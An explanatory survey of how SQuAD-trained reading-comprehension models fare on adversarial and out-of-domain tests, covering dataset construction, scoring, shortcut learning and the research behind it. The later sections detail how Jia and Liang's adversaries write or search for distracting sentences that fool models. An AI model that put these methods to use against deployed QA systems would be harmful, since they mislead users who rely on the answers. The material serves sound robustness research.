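# How reading-comprehension models trained on SQuAD perform on adversarial and out-of-domain tests

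## SQuAD, the models trained on it, and how their answers are scored

The Stanford Question Answering Dataset (SQuAD) is a collection of about 108,000 questions on paragraphs from Wikipedia. Researchers at Stanford University released it in 2016, and it became one of the most widely used tests of machine reading comprehension. The task is extractive question answering, in which the system gets a passage and a question and has to select the answer, a continuous stretch of the passage called a span. By 2019 the best models trained on SQuAD had passed the published human scores on the dataset's own test questions. The same models lose accuracy, in some cases most of it, on passages and questions that differ from their training data.

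*Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (Jia and Liang, 2017) gives an example based on a SQuAD paragraph about Super Bowl 50. The paragraph says that Peyton Manning, at 39, became the oldest quarterback ever to play in a Super Bowl, and that the previous record holder was John Elway, who won Super Bowl XXXIII at 38. The question is "What is the name of the quarterback who was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII?" BiDAF, a well-known model at the time, correctly answered "John Elway". Jia and Liang then added one sentence to the end of the paragraph: "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV." The correct answer was still Elway, because the new sentence is about a different player, number and game, but BiDAF's answer changed to "Jeff Dean".

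SQuAD scores can mislead about how models perform on other text in two ways. They can be too high, so that a model that scores 90 on SQuAD might score 75 on newspaper articles or product reviews. They can also rank models in the wrong order, so that the better of two models on SQuAD is the worse one elsewhere. The first problem can occur without the second. If every model loses 15 points on new text, their SQuAD scores are all too high but still rank them correctly.

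### Building the dataset

To build SQuAD, Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) drew 536 articles at random from the 10,000 English Wikipedia articles with the highest PageRank (a measure of how heavily other pages link to a page) and extracted 23,215 paragraphs. They hired crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online, to write up to five questions about each paragraph and highlight the answers in the text. They encouraged workers to ask hard questions in their own words, and disabled copy and paste on the paragraph to discourage borrowed phrasing. They recommended spending four minutes on each paragraph.

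The people who wrote SQuAD's questions could see the passage and knew it contained the answer. Search engine users usually write their queries without seeing such a passage or knowing whether an answer exists, and several of the datasets that researchers later used to test SQuAD models are built from their questions.

The researchers split the data by article, with 80% of the articles for training, 10% for development and 10% for testing. Version 1.1, which most later work uses, has 87,599 training questions, 10,570 development questions and 9,533 test questions. Stanford keeps the test questions private and runs submitted models on them itself, but the development questions are public, so many robustness studies start from the development set. Scores on the development and test sets measure in-domain accuracy, because the articles are new to the model but come from the same source by the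 same procedure as the training data.

Two people can agree on an answer but highlight slightly different words, so other workers supplied at least two more answers for every development and test question. About a third of the answers are names of people, places or other entities, and another third are common noun phrases such as "property damage". Dates and other numbers make up a fifth. The researchers labelled 192 development questions by hand and judged that 13.6% required combining information from more than one sentence.

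Every question in SQuAD 1.1 is supposed to have an answer in its paragraph. *Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) argues that this guarantee is one reason distracting sentences mislead models, because a model can succeed by picking the span that looks most related to the question without checking that the text supports it. The paper introduces SQuAD 2.0, which combines the existing questions with 53,775 new ones that have no answer in the paragraph. Crowdworkers wrote the new questions about things mentioned in the paragraph, and made sure the paragraph also contained a wrong answer of the right type. For example, a paragraph on wildlife law mentions an unnamed 1937 treaty on whaling and then the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940. A worker asked for the name of the 1937 treaty, which the paragraph does not give, but a model could wrongly answer with the Bald Eagle Protection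 Act. The researchers checked a sample of 100 new questions and found that 93 were truly unanswerable.

A system gets full marks for abstaining on an unanswerable question and nothing for any other response. About half the test questions in version 2.0 are unanswerable, so a program that always abstains scores 48.9 F1 (the word-overlap measure explained below). The best of the three systems that Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang tried reached 66.3 on version 2.0, while the same architecture had reached 85.8 on version 1.1. Scores on the two versions are therefore not comparable. From here on, a SQuAD score without a version number refers to version 1.1.

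### How a span model picks its answer

Most of the neural models in this literature share the same last step. In *MRQA 2019 Shared Task*, Fisch, Talmor and colleagues (2019) described a simple version that they built as the baseline for a competition on generalisation across datasets.

The program splits the question and the passage into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and joins them into one sequence with a marker between the two. An encoder, which is a large neural network, turns each token into a list of numbers that depends on the token and the rest of the sequence, including the question. A small network uses these numbers to compute the probability $p_{start}(i)$ that the answer begins at each passage token $i$, and a second small network computes the probability $p_{end}(j)$ that it ends at each token $j$. The model returns the span from $i$ to $j$ with the largest product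 $p_{start}(i) \times p_{end}(j)$.

In the copy of SQuAD on the data-sharing platform Hugging Face, another paragraph of the Super Bowl 50 article comes with the question "Which NFL team represented the AFC at Super Bowl 50?" The passage says that the AFC champion Denver Broncos defeated the NFC champion Carolina Panthers. To use invented figures, a model might give "Denver" a start probability of 0.7 and "Carolina" 0.2, and give "Broncos" an end probability of 0.6 and "Panthers" 0.3. The model would then answer "Denver Broncos", which has the highest score (0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42). "Carolina Panthers" scores 0.06. The runner-up, at 0.21, is the whole stretch of text from "Denver" to "Panthers", which is not a sensible answer. It scores this high because the two small networks predict the start and end independently.

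Training raises the probability the model assigns to the correct start and the correct end of each answer in the training questions. The procedure does not measure whether the chosen span is a good answer in absolute terms. The start probabilities add up to one over the passage, as do the end probabilities, so the model always chooses some span, and adding a sentence to the passage gives it more spans to choose from. Models for SQuAD 2.0 must also estimate the probability that the question has no answer. In Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang's experiments, the models abstained whenever that estimate exceeded a threshold tuned on the development set.

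Three models recur in the robustness tests, and they differ mainly in the encoder. BiDAF, from *Bidirectional Attention Flow for Machine Comprehension* (Seo, Kembhavi and colleagues, 2016), combines representations of characters, words and context. It links question and passage in both directions through attention, a learned weighting of how relevant words are to one another. For BERT, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, first trained a network on large amounts of unlabelled text, using the words on both sides of every position. They then fine-tuned it, that is, trained it further on a single task such as SQuAD, with one added output layer. XLNet, from *XLNet* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2019), also uses context from both sides, but it learns by predicting words one after another, whereas BERT fills in masked words. According to *A Comparative Study of Transformer-Based Language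 Models on Extractive Question Answering* (2021), this change addresses two weaknesses of BERT: its training method ignores how the masked words depend on one another, and its pretraining text contains many masks, unlike the text used for fine-tuning.

### Exact match and F1

Two numbers summarise how well a model did. Both ignore punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the".

Exact match (EM) is the percentage of predictions that are identical to one of the reference answers. F1 gives partial credit for shared words. Precision, $P$, is the share of the predicted words that occur in the reference answer, and recall, $R$, is the share of the reference answer's words that occur in the prediction. F1 is their harmonic mean:

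$$F1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

All three reference answers to the question about the AFC are "Denver Broncos". If a model returns "the Denver Broncos team", the scoring program drops "the", which leaves three words. Two of the three are in the reference, so precision is 2/3. Both words of the reference are in the prediction, so recall is 1. F1 is then (2 × 2/3 × 1) / (2/3 + 1) = 0.8. EM is 0 because the extra word "team" prevents an exact match. The answer "the Denver Broncos" would score 1 on both measures, and "Carolina Panthers" would score 0 on both.

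When the reference answers differ, the program uses the prediction's highest F1 score against any of them. It then averages these scores over all questions. Papers usually multiply the result by 100, so the example above counts as 80 points.

F1 measures word overlap rather than meaning. One reference answer in SQuAD is "19 October 1512"; a model that answered "19 October 1521" would be wrong by nine years but still get an F1 of 67. A model that finds the right phrase but habitually includes one extra word gets no credit on EM and loses only a little F1, whereas a model that answers "Jeff Dean" instead of "John Elway" scores zero on both. A large fall in EM with a small fall in F1 therefore suggests trouble with the boundaries of the span.

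### From 51 to 95 points, and the human scores beside them

The first model on SQuAD was a logistic regression (a simple statistical classifier) that used features Rajpurkar and colleagues designed by hand. It reached 51.0 F1, and neural networks overtook it within months. The other figures below come from Stanford University's public leaderboard for the private test set, and all are for single models rather than ensembles, which combine the predictions of several trained models.

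| Date | Model | EM | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Logistic regression (SQuAD 1.0) | 40.4 | 51.0 |
| August 2016 | Match-LSTM | 60.5 | 70.7 |
| November 2016 | BiDAF | 68.0 | 77.3 |
| November 2017 | BiDAF with self-attention and ELMo | 78.6 | 85.8 |
| October 2018 | BERT | 85.1 | 91.8 |
| May 2019 | XLNet | 89.9 | 95.1 |
| July 2021 | ANNA | 90.6 | 95.7 |

Match-LSTM is an early neural model from the same generation as BiDAF. ELMo is a set of word representations that a network learns from unlabelled text before it sees any questions. Most of the rise in scores had happened by the spring of 2019. Two years after XLNet, ANNA, a model from LG AI Research, had added only 0.6 F1.

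The leaderboard for SQuAD 1.1 lists human performance as 82.3 EM and 91.2 F1. An ensemble from Microsoft Research Asia passed the human EM score in January 2018, and by October of that year a single BERT model had passed the human F1 score as well. How much these comparisons mean depends on who the humans were and how the researchers scored their answers.

To estimate human accuracy on SQuAD 1.0, Rajpurkar and colleagues treated the second crowdworker answer to each question as a prediction and scored it against the remaining answers. On the test set, this gave 77.0 EM and 86.8 F1. They found that most mismatches were over inessential words, such as "monsoon trough" against "movement of the monsoon trough", and few were real disagreements about the answer. Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang later pointed out that scoring one person's answer this way probably understates human accuracy. For SQuAD 2.0,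 they collected an average of 4.8 answers per question and used the majority answer, which reduces the effect of individual mistakes. Jia and Liang also took a majority vote, over three workers, and got 92.6 F1 on unaltered SQuAD examples.

All of these people were crowdworkers who got no feedback on their answers and had no particular reason to know how much detail a SQuAD answer usually includes. A model learns this from more than 87,000 examples. Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, answered questions themselves after practising on 500 training examples with the reference answers to compare. They averaged 95.1 F1, the same as XLNet. XLNet therefore scores about four points higher than the leaderboard's humans, but no higher than people who had practised the format. The second comparison seems fairer, and it suggests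 that a good part of the apparent human shortfall on SQuAD came from unfamiliarity with the format rather than difficulty with reading.

### Changing the test

All the scores in the table measure in-domain accuracy. Out-of-distribution tests use passages, questions or collection methods that differ from those used for the training data, and the meaning of a lower score depends on which of these differ.

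The "Jeff Dean" case is an edit to an existing example. The researcher keeps the question and answer but changes the passage (other tests reword the question instead), then compares the model's output before and after. The original example serves as a control, so if the model answered it correctly and got the edited version wrong, the edit caused the error. This holds only if the reference answer is still correct after the edit, which is why Jia and Liang also had people answer the edited examples. These tests don't measure how often a model would encounter similar text in ordinary use. Researchers design the edits to cause errors, and in some tests they try several on the same model and keep the most damaging one, so the drop in score depends on how hard they tried as well as on the model's weakness.

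Miller and colleagues left the examples alone and changed the source. They repeated the SQuAD procedure on New York Times articles, Reddit posts and Amazon product reviews, with the same worksheet, instructions and worker qualifications, the same hourly pay after inflation, and passages of matching length. A difference of this sort, which arises from a real change of source and not from edits meant to cause errors, is a natural distribution shift. Let $S$ be the original test questions and $D$ the larger population from which they come, let $S'$ and $D'$ be the same for the new questions, and let $L$ be a model's average loss, a measure of its errors. The gap between old and new then has three parts:

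$$L_S - L_{S'} = (L_S - L_D) + (L_D - L_{D'}) + (L_{D'} - L_{S'})$$

The first bracket is the advantage a model may have on the old questions because its developers chose designs that happened to suit them over years of leaderboard submissions. The second is the effect of the new text. The third is chance variation in which new questions were drawn, and it is small with samples of 8,000 to 10,000. To separate the first bracket from the second, Miller and colleagues also built a new test set from Wikipedia, where the text should make no difference. Scores on that set differed from the old ones by only 1.5 F1 on average, so neither years of reuse nor small departures from the original procedure can explain large losses on the other sources.

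With this design, researchers can attribute a drop in score to the source text as a whole, but not to any one feature of it. Reddit posts differ from Wikipedia in vocabulary, topic and tone, and people ask different questions about them. The new questions are also not paired with old ones, so a researcher cannot identify the change that made a particular answer wrong. The new questions might also be harder for anyone, so Miller and colleagues measured their own scores on every set as well as the models'.

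A third option is to test a SQuAD model on another dataset. Fisch and colleagues converted 18 question-answering datasets to one extractive format, and these can differ from SQuAD in several ways at once. The people who wrote the NewsQA questions saw only a news article's headline and summary, and others then looked for the answers in the full text. NewsQA passages average 599 tokens, compared with 137 in SQuAD. Natural Questions consists of real Google queries, which crowdworkers later matched with answers on a Wikipedia page. TriviaQA takes its questions from quiz websites and its passages from a web search on each question, so a passage may contain the answer string without supporting the answer.

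Miller and colleagues object that a drop in a model's score between datasets such as SQuAD and NewsQA is hard to interpret. Human scores on the two differ by 10 F1 points, so part of the model's drop may come from how people wrote and marked the questions. The objection is sound if the aim is to find the cause of the drop. But a company that uses a SQuAD-trained model for search changes the passages, the askers and their reasons for asking all at once, so a comparison between datasets that differ in several ways may be more informative for it.

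## What a model can get right on SQuAD without understanding the passage

A shortcut is a rule that works on most training questions without the understanding they are meant to require. Training on SQuAD rewards a model for returning the right span by any method, so it does little to discourage shortcuts. The way people write questions makes shortcuts common. According to *To Test Machine Comprehension, Start by Defining Comprehension* (2020), people given little guidance on what to ask tend to write simple questions that a reader can answer from the wording alone. They also leave out questions whose answers seem obvious to them, even when those answers are essential to understanding the text.

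### The main shortcuts

The word "when" calls for a date, "who" for a person and "how many" for a number. If a passage contains only one date, a reader can answer a "when" question without looking at the rest of the question. *What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Easier?* (Sugawara et al., 2018) gives an example from a SQuAD paragraph about the film *Spectre*. The question is "When did hackers get into the Sony Pictures e-mail system?" and the only date in the text is November 2014. The BiDAF model answered "November 2014" both when it was given the full question and when it was given only the word "When".

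A model can also pick the sentence that shares the most words with the question and take the answer from there. It can answer the SQuAD question "Why do these defections occur?" without knowing what a defection is, because the passage has a sentence that begins "Most of these defections occur because of", followed by the answer, "economic or financial factors".

A model can answer more questions by combining type matching and word matching than by using either alone. *Making Neural QA as Simple as Possible but not Simpler* (Weissenborn, Wiese and Seiffe, 2017) gives the example of a question asking when building activity occurred on St. Kazimierz Church. The passage first says that building took place in many palaces and churches, and a later sentence lists Krasinski Palace (1677-1683), Wilanow Palace (1677-1696) and St. Kazimierz Church (1688-1692). A model can find the answer without combining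 the two sentences, although the question seems to require it, because "when" narrows the candidates to three date ranges and only one of them is next to the church's name.

A model can use some shortcuts without reading the question. Suppose a paragraph opens with "The bridge opened in 1932" and later mentions repairs in 1958. A model that always picks the date in the first sentence will correctly answer when the bridge opened, but not when it was repaired. *Think Twice* (Mikula, Štefánik and colleagues, 2023) lists seven features of SQuAD that a model could exploit, including answer position. It cites earlier evidence that models tend to choose answers from the first two sentences of a passage, where the answers to people's questions are most likely to be. It also lists answer length, because models trained on SQuAD make more mistakes when the correct answer is long.

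Finally, some words occur more often in right answers than in wrong ones. This matters most in multiple-choice tests, where a model can compare the options without reading the passage. In *Which Shortcut Solution Do Question Answering Models Prefer to Learn?*, Shinoda, Sugawara and Aizawa (2022) found that "and" was the word most strongly correlated with whether an option was correct in RACE, a set of English exam questions with four options each. They measured these correlations only on multiple-choice datasets. SQuAD has no list of options, but a model trained on it could still learn that some kinds of phrase are more likely to be answers.

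### Two readers with the same score

A model's overall score on held-out SQuAD questions can't reveal that it relies on a shortcut, because the shortcut works about as often on those questions as on the training questions. Suppose, for example, that word matching gives the right answer to 90% of SQuAD questions. Reader A only matches words, while reader B understands the passages but carelessly misses a random 10% of the questions. Both score 90%, and a larger test set from the same source would only measure those scores more precisely. On new questions where word matching works only 40% of the time, A would score 40% and B would still score 90%.

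Someone who has already thought of the shortcut and can identify the questions on which it works can tell the two readers apart using SQuAD alone. A would score 100 on those questions and 0 on the others, while B would score 90 on both. Sugawara and colleagues split questions in this way. For each question, they found the passage sentence that contained the most question words, ignoring word endings and very common words, and checked whether the answer was in that sentence. They trained BiDAF separately on each dataset and compared its scores on the two groups of questions.

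| Dataset | Sentences per passage | Answer is in the most similar sentence | BiDAF F1 on these questions | BiDAF F1 on the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 5.2 | 76.3% | 80.6 | 66.4 |
| NewsQA | 30.3 | 46.3% | 59.7 | 53.5 |
| TriviaQA (Wikipedia) | 28.5 | 20.5% | 65.1 | 45.2 |

A sentence chosen at random from a SQuAD passage would contain the answer about a fifth of the time, so 76.3% is high. The figure falls to 20.5% on TriviaQA, so the invented fall from 90% to 40% looks quite realistic.

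BiDAF scores 66.4 F1 on SQuAD questions whose answer lies outside the sentence most similar to the question, only 14 points lower than on the other questions. A model that only matched words would do far worse, so BiDAF might have read the passage properly or used another shortcut. Sugawara and colleagues therefore also excluded the questions on which BiDAF got any credit after seeing only the first two words of the question. This left a hard subset of 15.7% of the questions, on which BiDAF scored 45.2 F1, compared with 77.2 on the whole development set.

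That figure probably makes BiDAF look more dependent on shortcuts than it is. The researchers chose the hard questions partly by BiDAF's own failures, so its low score partly reflects how they were selected. The hard questions also differ in ways that might make them harder for people. In hand-labelled samples of 30 easy and 30 hard questions, 13.3% of the hard ones were ambiguous, compared with 3.3% of the easy ones. Among the valid questions, 47.8% of the hard ones required outside knowledge, compared with 22.7% of the easy ones.

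Mikula and colleagues split the SQuAD development set in two by each of their seven features and measured a model's exact match on each part, using 100 random samples of 800 questions. To avoid counting chance differences, they measured the gap between a low estimate of the higher score and a high estimate of the lower one. As a control for question difficulty, they scored SQuAD's human annotators against one another on the same splits. If people also do worse on the same part, a gap as large as theirs could come from harder questions. They warn that a model can also shrink its gap by getting worse on the easier part, so the gap should be reported with the score on the worse part.

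In the same study, models trained on other question-answering datasets relied on the same features to a comparable degree, by the same measure. A new dataset therefore reveals Reader A's reliance on matching only if matching works less often there, which a different source doesn't guarantee.

### How much a model can answer from part of the input

Weissenborn and colleagues turned type and word matching into a small neural program. It takes the expected answer type from the question word, or from the noun phrase after "what" or "which", and compares this with every span of up to ten words and the words next to it. It also measures how many question words occur within 5, 10 and 20 words on either side of the span. The score of a span that runs from word $s$ to word $e$ is the sum of the two parts:

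$$g(s,e) = g_{type}(s,e) + g_{ctxt}(s,e)$$

The program works mostly with averages and counts, so it can't follow the grammar of a sentence. It reached 56.2 F1 on the development set, five points above the logistic regression that came with SQuAD and about 20 points below the best systems of the time.

The researchers then built FastQA, which reads the words in order with a recurrent network and has no complex mechanism for comparing the question with the passage. A basic version scored 58.2 F1. Marking whether each passage word also occurs in the question raised this to 71.8. The finished FastQA scored 77.1 on the private test set, almost the same as BiDAF's 77.3. The large gain from this mark suggests that much of SQuAD depends on shared words. Weissenborn and colleagues also offer a less damning explanation, which is that a network that reads the passage without knowing the question has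 to keep track of everything anyone might ask.

Sugawara and colleagues shortened SQuAD questions, which average 11.8 words. Given only the first four words of each question, BiDAF scored 44.6 F1. Given only the first two, it scored 25.0 F1 overall and got at least half the maximum score on 22.4% of the questions.

Kaushik and Lipton (2018), in *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, went further and made either the question or the passage useless. In one test, they paired each passage and answer with a random question. In the other, they replaced each SQuAD passage with random words and scattered the answers to all of its questions among them in random order. For SQuAD they used QANet, one of the best models on it at the time. They used a different model for the other datasets below, which ask for a missing word or name.

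| Dataset | Full input | Question only | Passage only |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (F1) | 79.1 | 4.0 | 14.8 |
| CNN news articles (accuracy, %) | 77.8 | 25.6 | 38.3 |
| Who-did-What (accuracy, %) | 67.0 | 41.8 | 52.2 |
| Children's Book Test, named entities (accuracy, %) | 74.9 | 50.6 | 40.8 |

Kaushik and Lipton report that models given only the passage answered more than half the questions correctly on 14 of the 20 tasks in bAbI, a dataset that a program generates from templates. They concluded that SQuAD was "unusually carefully-designed", and that SQuAD and CNN were better constructed than the other datasets they examined.

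SQuAD's format accounts for some of this advantage. Who-did-What has an average of 3.5 candidate answers per question, so guessing gets more than a quarter of the questions right, whereas a random span from a SQuAD passage is almost never correct. SQuAD also has between four and five questions per paragraph, usually with different answers. A model given only the passage can therefore get only about one in five right, even if it always picks a span that answers one of them. QANet's passage-only exact match was 10.9%, about half of that maximum.

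Word matching needs both the question and the passage, so Kaushik and Lipton's test, which removes one or the other, can't detect it. A dataset can do well on the test even if a word matcher could answer many of its questions. Their result is more informative about shortcuts that don't need the question. Without any information about the question, QANet got at most 14.8 F1 from where answers usually appear and what they usually look like. A model given both the question and the passage could still use these cues to choose between candidates that fit the question equally well.

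### Which rule a model learns first

The experiments with missing inputs show that shortcuts are available, but not that a model given the whole question and passage uses them. To study whether models do, *Why Machine Reading Comprehension Models Learn Shortcuts?* (Lai, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) controlled how often a shortcut worked in the training data.

Lai et al. (2021) made two versions of several thousand SQuAD examples. To study type matching, they reworded each question by translating it into German, then Chinese, then back into English, and kept it only if the result shared few words with the answer sentence. The challenging version kept the whole passage, while the shortcut version left out every sentence that contained another possible answer of the right type but not the correct answer. For "When did Luther graduate?", the challenging passage says that Luther entered the University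 of Erfurt in 1501 and received his master's degree in 1506. A model has to connect "graduate" with "received his master's degree" to choose between the dates. The shortcut passage mentions only 1506, so a model can answer correctly by picking the only date.

A second dataset, for word matching, has two versions. The shortcut version contains both the original answer sentence and a paraphrase of it, while the challenging version contains only the paraphrase. In a manual check of 80 examples, 76 were answerable. Of the 36 answerable challenging examples, 30 required recognising a paraphrase.

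BERT learned the shortcut questions faster than the challenging ones and needed less capacity to do so. When the shortcut was type matching, it reached 90 F1 on its training questions after 250 steps, compared with 350 when it trained on the challenging versions. When the researchers hid most of the numbers in BERT's last layer from the part that picks the answer, BERT could reach 91 F1 on shortcut questions with 96 of them, but needed 384 for the challenging questions.

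When Lai and colleagues mixed shortcut and challenging questions in training, scores on shortcut questions again rose first. With 90% shortcut questions, BiDAF settled at about 85 F1 on shortcut test questions and hardly improved on challenging ones over the next 800 steps. With 10%, the gap between its scores on the two kinds reached 27 points early on and then narrowed to 24. They argue that each training step changes the model in the direction that reduces its errors fastest, and learning the shortcut does that first. If the shortcut already answers nine questions in ten, the remaining errors are too few to make the model learn much else.

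BiDAF scored 69 F1 on challenging test questions when it was trained only on challenging ones, and 55 when 90% of its training questions had a shortcut. Part of this drop may come from having too few challenging questions to train on, since only about 630 of the 6,306 training questions then required the model to recognise a paraphrase. But the model's errors fit the shortcut explanation. When more than 70% of the training questions had shortcuts, BiDAF used only the "when" in the Luther question and could no longer pick out the right date.

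Shinoda and colleagues asked which shortcut a model learns when several work equally well. They trained BERT and RoBERTa (which has BERT's architecture but more pretraining) on SQuAD questions whose answer was in the passage's first sentence, was in the sentence sharing the longest run of words with the question, and was the only name, date or other entity of its type in the passage. They then tested the models on questions where only one of these three shortcuts worked, or none did. Throughout training, both models did best where only the position shortcut worked. They also did better where only word matching or only type matching worked than where no shortcut did, so they had learned a mixture of the three.

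The researchers also measured how easy each rule is to learn on its own. They selected examples on which only one rule worked, and added these to the training set in portions. They trained a new model each time and tested it on the next portion. If $\theta_i$ is the model trained on the first $t_i$ examples, the total cost in bits is

$$L = \sum_{i}\sum_{n=t_i+1}^{t_{i+1}} -\log_2 p_{\theta_i}(y_n \mid x_n)$$

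where $p_{\theta_i}(y_n \mid x_n)$ is the probability that the model gives to the right answer $y_n$ for the input $x_n$. A model that quickly becomes confident in the right answers has a low total. On SQuAD, BERT needed 4.65 kilobits for position, 4.94 for word matching and 5.75 for type matching. For RoBERTa, word matching was cheapest at 3.73, followed by position at 4.22. Answer position was clearly the easiest for both models on Natural Questions, but on SQuAD its lead is small and depends on the model.

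A model can learn a rule easily but not rely on it much after ordinary training. In Shinoda and colleagues' biased training set, the answer was always in the first sentence, which isn't true of SQuAD as a whole. Lai and colleagues cite an earlier result in which shuffling the sentences of SQuAD passages lowered BERT-large's performance by only about 1.2%. A model that relied heavily on the first sentence should have lost much more.

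### Whether models trained on ordinary SQuAD use the shortcuts

Researchers have tested whether models actually use a shortcut that would work most directly on another task, natural language inference, in which a model decides whether one sentence (the premise) implies another (the hypothesis). Models that see only the hypothesis do better than chance on several datasets, which led people to suspect that models given both sentences ignored the premise. In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) took examples that a hypothesis-only model got right and edited the premise so that the correct label changed. A model that ignored the premise would have kept its old answer, but the models given both sentences could still use the premise to override strong cues in the hypothesis.

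The finding doesn't hold for every task and dataset. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) extended the method to more of them and found that models given the full input sometimes rely on only part of it. A high score from partial input is therefore a reason to suspect a shortcut, but a further test is needed to find out whether a given model uses it.

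By this standard, Kaushik and Lipton's experiments show only that shortcuts are available, as do Weissenborn and colleagues' matching program and most of Sugawara and colleagues' measurements. Lai and colleagues and Shinoda and colleagues show that models use shortcuts, because their models fail where the shortcut fails, but they trained those models on data selected or altered to make shortcuts work. For models trained on ordinary SQuAD, much of the evidence comes from which questions they get wrong.

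Weissenborn and colleagues examined 55 of FastQA's errors by hand and attributed about 35 to simply matching the expected answer type and the question's words. They found that the same rule covered 44 of 50 correct answers, and concluded that FastQA, and probably other models, had mostly learned this rule. The errors are better evidence for this than the correct answers, because a reader who understood the passage would have given the same 44 correct answers.

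Rondeau and Hazen (2018), in *Systematic Error Analysis of the Stanford Question Answering Dataset*, worried that people who inspect errors by hand will find whatever explanation they expect, and may not check whether it also applies to questions the model answered correctly. They collected answers to all the development questions from six systems, which were single and ensemble versions of BiDAF and two other models. They called a question easy if all six systems gave an exact match, and the same 55.6% of questions met that standard for every system. They then tried to predict which questions were easy from simple measurements of the text.

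Each predictor's score is the chance that it ranks a random easy question above a random question from the rest, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. How hard the text was for people to read scored 0.54, barely better than guessing. The number of question words near the correct answer scored 0.60, and a combination of features, including the number of rival answers of the same type, scored 0.71. Of the questions whose answer was a name, date or other named entity, 72.1% were easy for the systems, compared with 44.4% of the others.

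One failure is especially hard to explain without type matching. In the passage, the National Football League announced on June 4, 2014 that the Super Bowl's name would temporarily drop Roman numerals, which would return for Super Bowl LI. The question was when Roman numerals would be used again. All six systems answered with the date of the announcement, the only date in the passage.

Rondeau and Hazen concluded that the systems find candidates of an acceptable answer type and then choose the one with the most question words around it. Their results fit this well, but a score of 0.71 leaves much unexplained, and questions with many matching words nearby may be easier for any reader. They also measured existing questions without changing them. The sentence that Jia and Liang added to the Super Bowl 50 passage is closer to Srikanth and Rudinger's edits, because it leaves the correct answer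 unchanged and adds another that a word-matching model could choose.

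## Misleading sentences added to the passage

Jia and Liang scored models by their adversarial accuracy, which is the average F1 after an adversary has altered every example. The adversary is a procedure $A$ that takes a passage $p$, a question $q$, the correct answer $a$ and, if necessary, the model $f$ itself, and returns a new passage, question and answer. Over a test set $D$, the score is

$$\mathrm{Adv}(f) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(p,q,a)\in D} v\big(A(p,q,a,f),\,f\big)$$

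where $v$ is the F1 of the model's answer on the altered example.

The altered example must meet two conditions. It must be valid, meaning a person who read the new passage would still judge the reference answer correct. Otherwise the model could lose points for a right answer. It must also be close to the original, because a low score on an entirely different example would not show the effect of the change. Jia and Liang don't define closeness precisely, but in their tests it means adding one short piece of text to the passage and changing nothing else.

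### Why the test adds text

In the best-known attacks on image classifiers, researchers change the pixels of a picture by amounts too small for a person to notice. The picture still shows the same thing, so a classifier that changes its answer is oversensitive. The closest equivalent for text would be to paraphrase the passage or question, but this is hard to automate reliably because most edits to a sentence change its meaning.

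Jia and Liang used this difficulty to test for the opposite weakness, overstability. They compared "Tesla moved to the city of Chicago in 1880" with "Tadakatsu moved to the city of Chicago in 1881". Only two words differ, but the second sentence is useless to someone asking where Tesla moved in 1880. A model that takes its answer from the second sentence has missed the change in meaning.

The adversaries add a distractor sentence $s$ to the end of the passage $p$, producing $p+s$. The example stays valid as long as $s$ doesn't contradict the correct answer, even if $s$ shares most of its words with the question.

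Jia and Liang put the misleading sentence at the end of the passage, a choice they describe as somewhat arbitrary. A sentence in the middle could separate a pronoun from the name it refers to, and one at the beginning would take the place of the topic sentence. They also tested a variant that put the sentence at the beginning and used a different set of fake answers. A BiDAF model with ordinary training scored 34.8 F1 with the sentence at the end and 34.3 with the variant, which suggests that models don't fail only because they give too much weight to the end of a passage. The position matters more for models retrained on such sentences, which can learn to ignore the end of the passage.

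### How AddSent writes a sentence

AddSent, the main adversary, produces grammatical sentences in four steps. Jia and Liang illustrate the steps with the question "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?"

The program first changes the meaning of the question by replacing nouns and adjectives with antonyms from WordNet, a database of English words and the relations between them. It replaces each name or number with the nearest word of the same part of speech in GloVe, a collection of word vectors in which words that occur in similar contexts lie close together. For example, "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" becomes "What NBC division handles foreign television distribution?" If the program can't change any word, it returns the original example.

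It then picks a fake answer of the same type as the real one. Jia and Liang set up 26 answer types, such as people, dates and abbreviations, and chose one fake answer for each by hand. The fake person is always Jeff Dean. The answer to the ABC question is a proper noun that the software didn't recognise as any particular kind of name, so its fake answer is "Central Park".

In the third step, about 50 handwritten grammatical rules turn the altered question and the fake answer into the statement "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution." This sentence keeps "division", "handles", "television" and "distribution" from the question, and its answer is a proper noun, so it can mislead a model that uses either of the main shortcuts.

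Rule-generated sentences are often clumsy, so crowdworkers repair them in the last step. Five workers edit each sentence separately, and three others remove any version that is ungrammatical or contradicts the correct answer. AddSent tries each remaining version on the model and keeps the one that produces the worst answer. If none remains, it returns the original example.

### Choosing the text without the model, or by search

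To choose the version a model does worst on, AddSent has to run the model a few times on each question, but it uses only the model's answers. AddOneSent adds one of the approved sentences at random without running the model, so every model gets the same test.

AddAny searches for the ten words that most reduce a model's F1 score, without requiring them to be grammatical. It starts with ten random words from a list of the 1,000 most frequent in English, then goes through the ten positions in random order. At each position, it tries 20 random common words and every word of the question. It keeps the word that most lowers the model's expected F1, calculated from the probabilities the model assigns to different answers. The search stops as soon as the model's top answer shares no word with the correct one. If this hasn't happened after three passes, AddAny adds four new random starting sequences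 and continues for up to three more passes.

AddAny needs the model's probabilities as well as its answers, because most single-word changes leave the top answer unchanged, so answers alone can't guide the search. It can also require running the model thousands of times for one question. AddCommon uses the same search but doesn't add the question's words to the candidates.

Jia and Liang ran all four tests on single and ensemble versions of BiDAF and Match-LSTM, using 1,000 randomly chosen questions from the SQuAD development set.

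| Test | Added text | Required from the model | Average F1 of four models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original passages | None | Nothing | 75.7 |
| AddOneSent | Random approved sentence | Nothing | 43.4 |
| AddSent | Worst approved sentence | Answers | 31.3 |
| AddCommon | Ten common words | Answer probabilities | 46.1 |
| AddAny | Ten common or question words | Answer probabilities | 6.7 |

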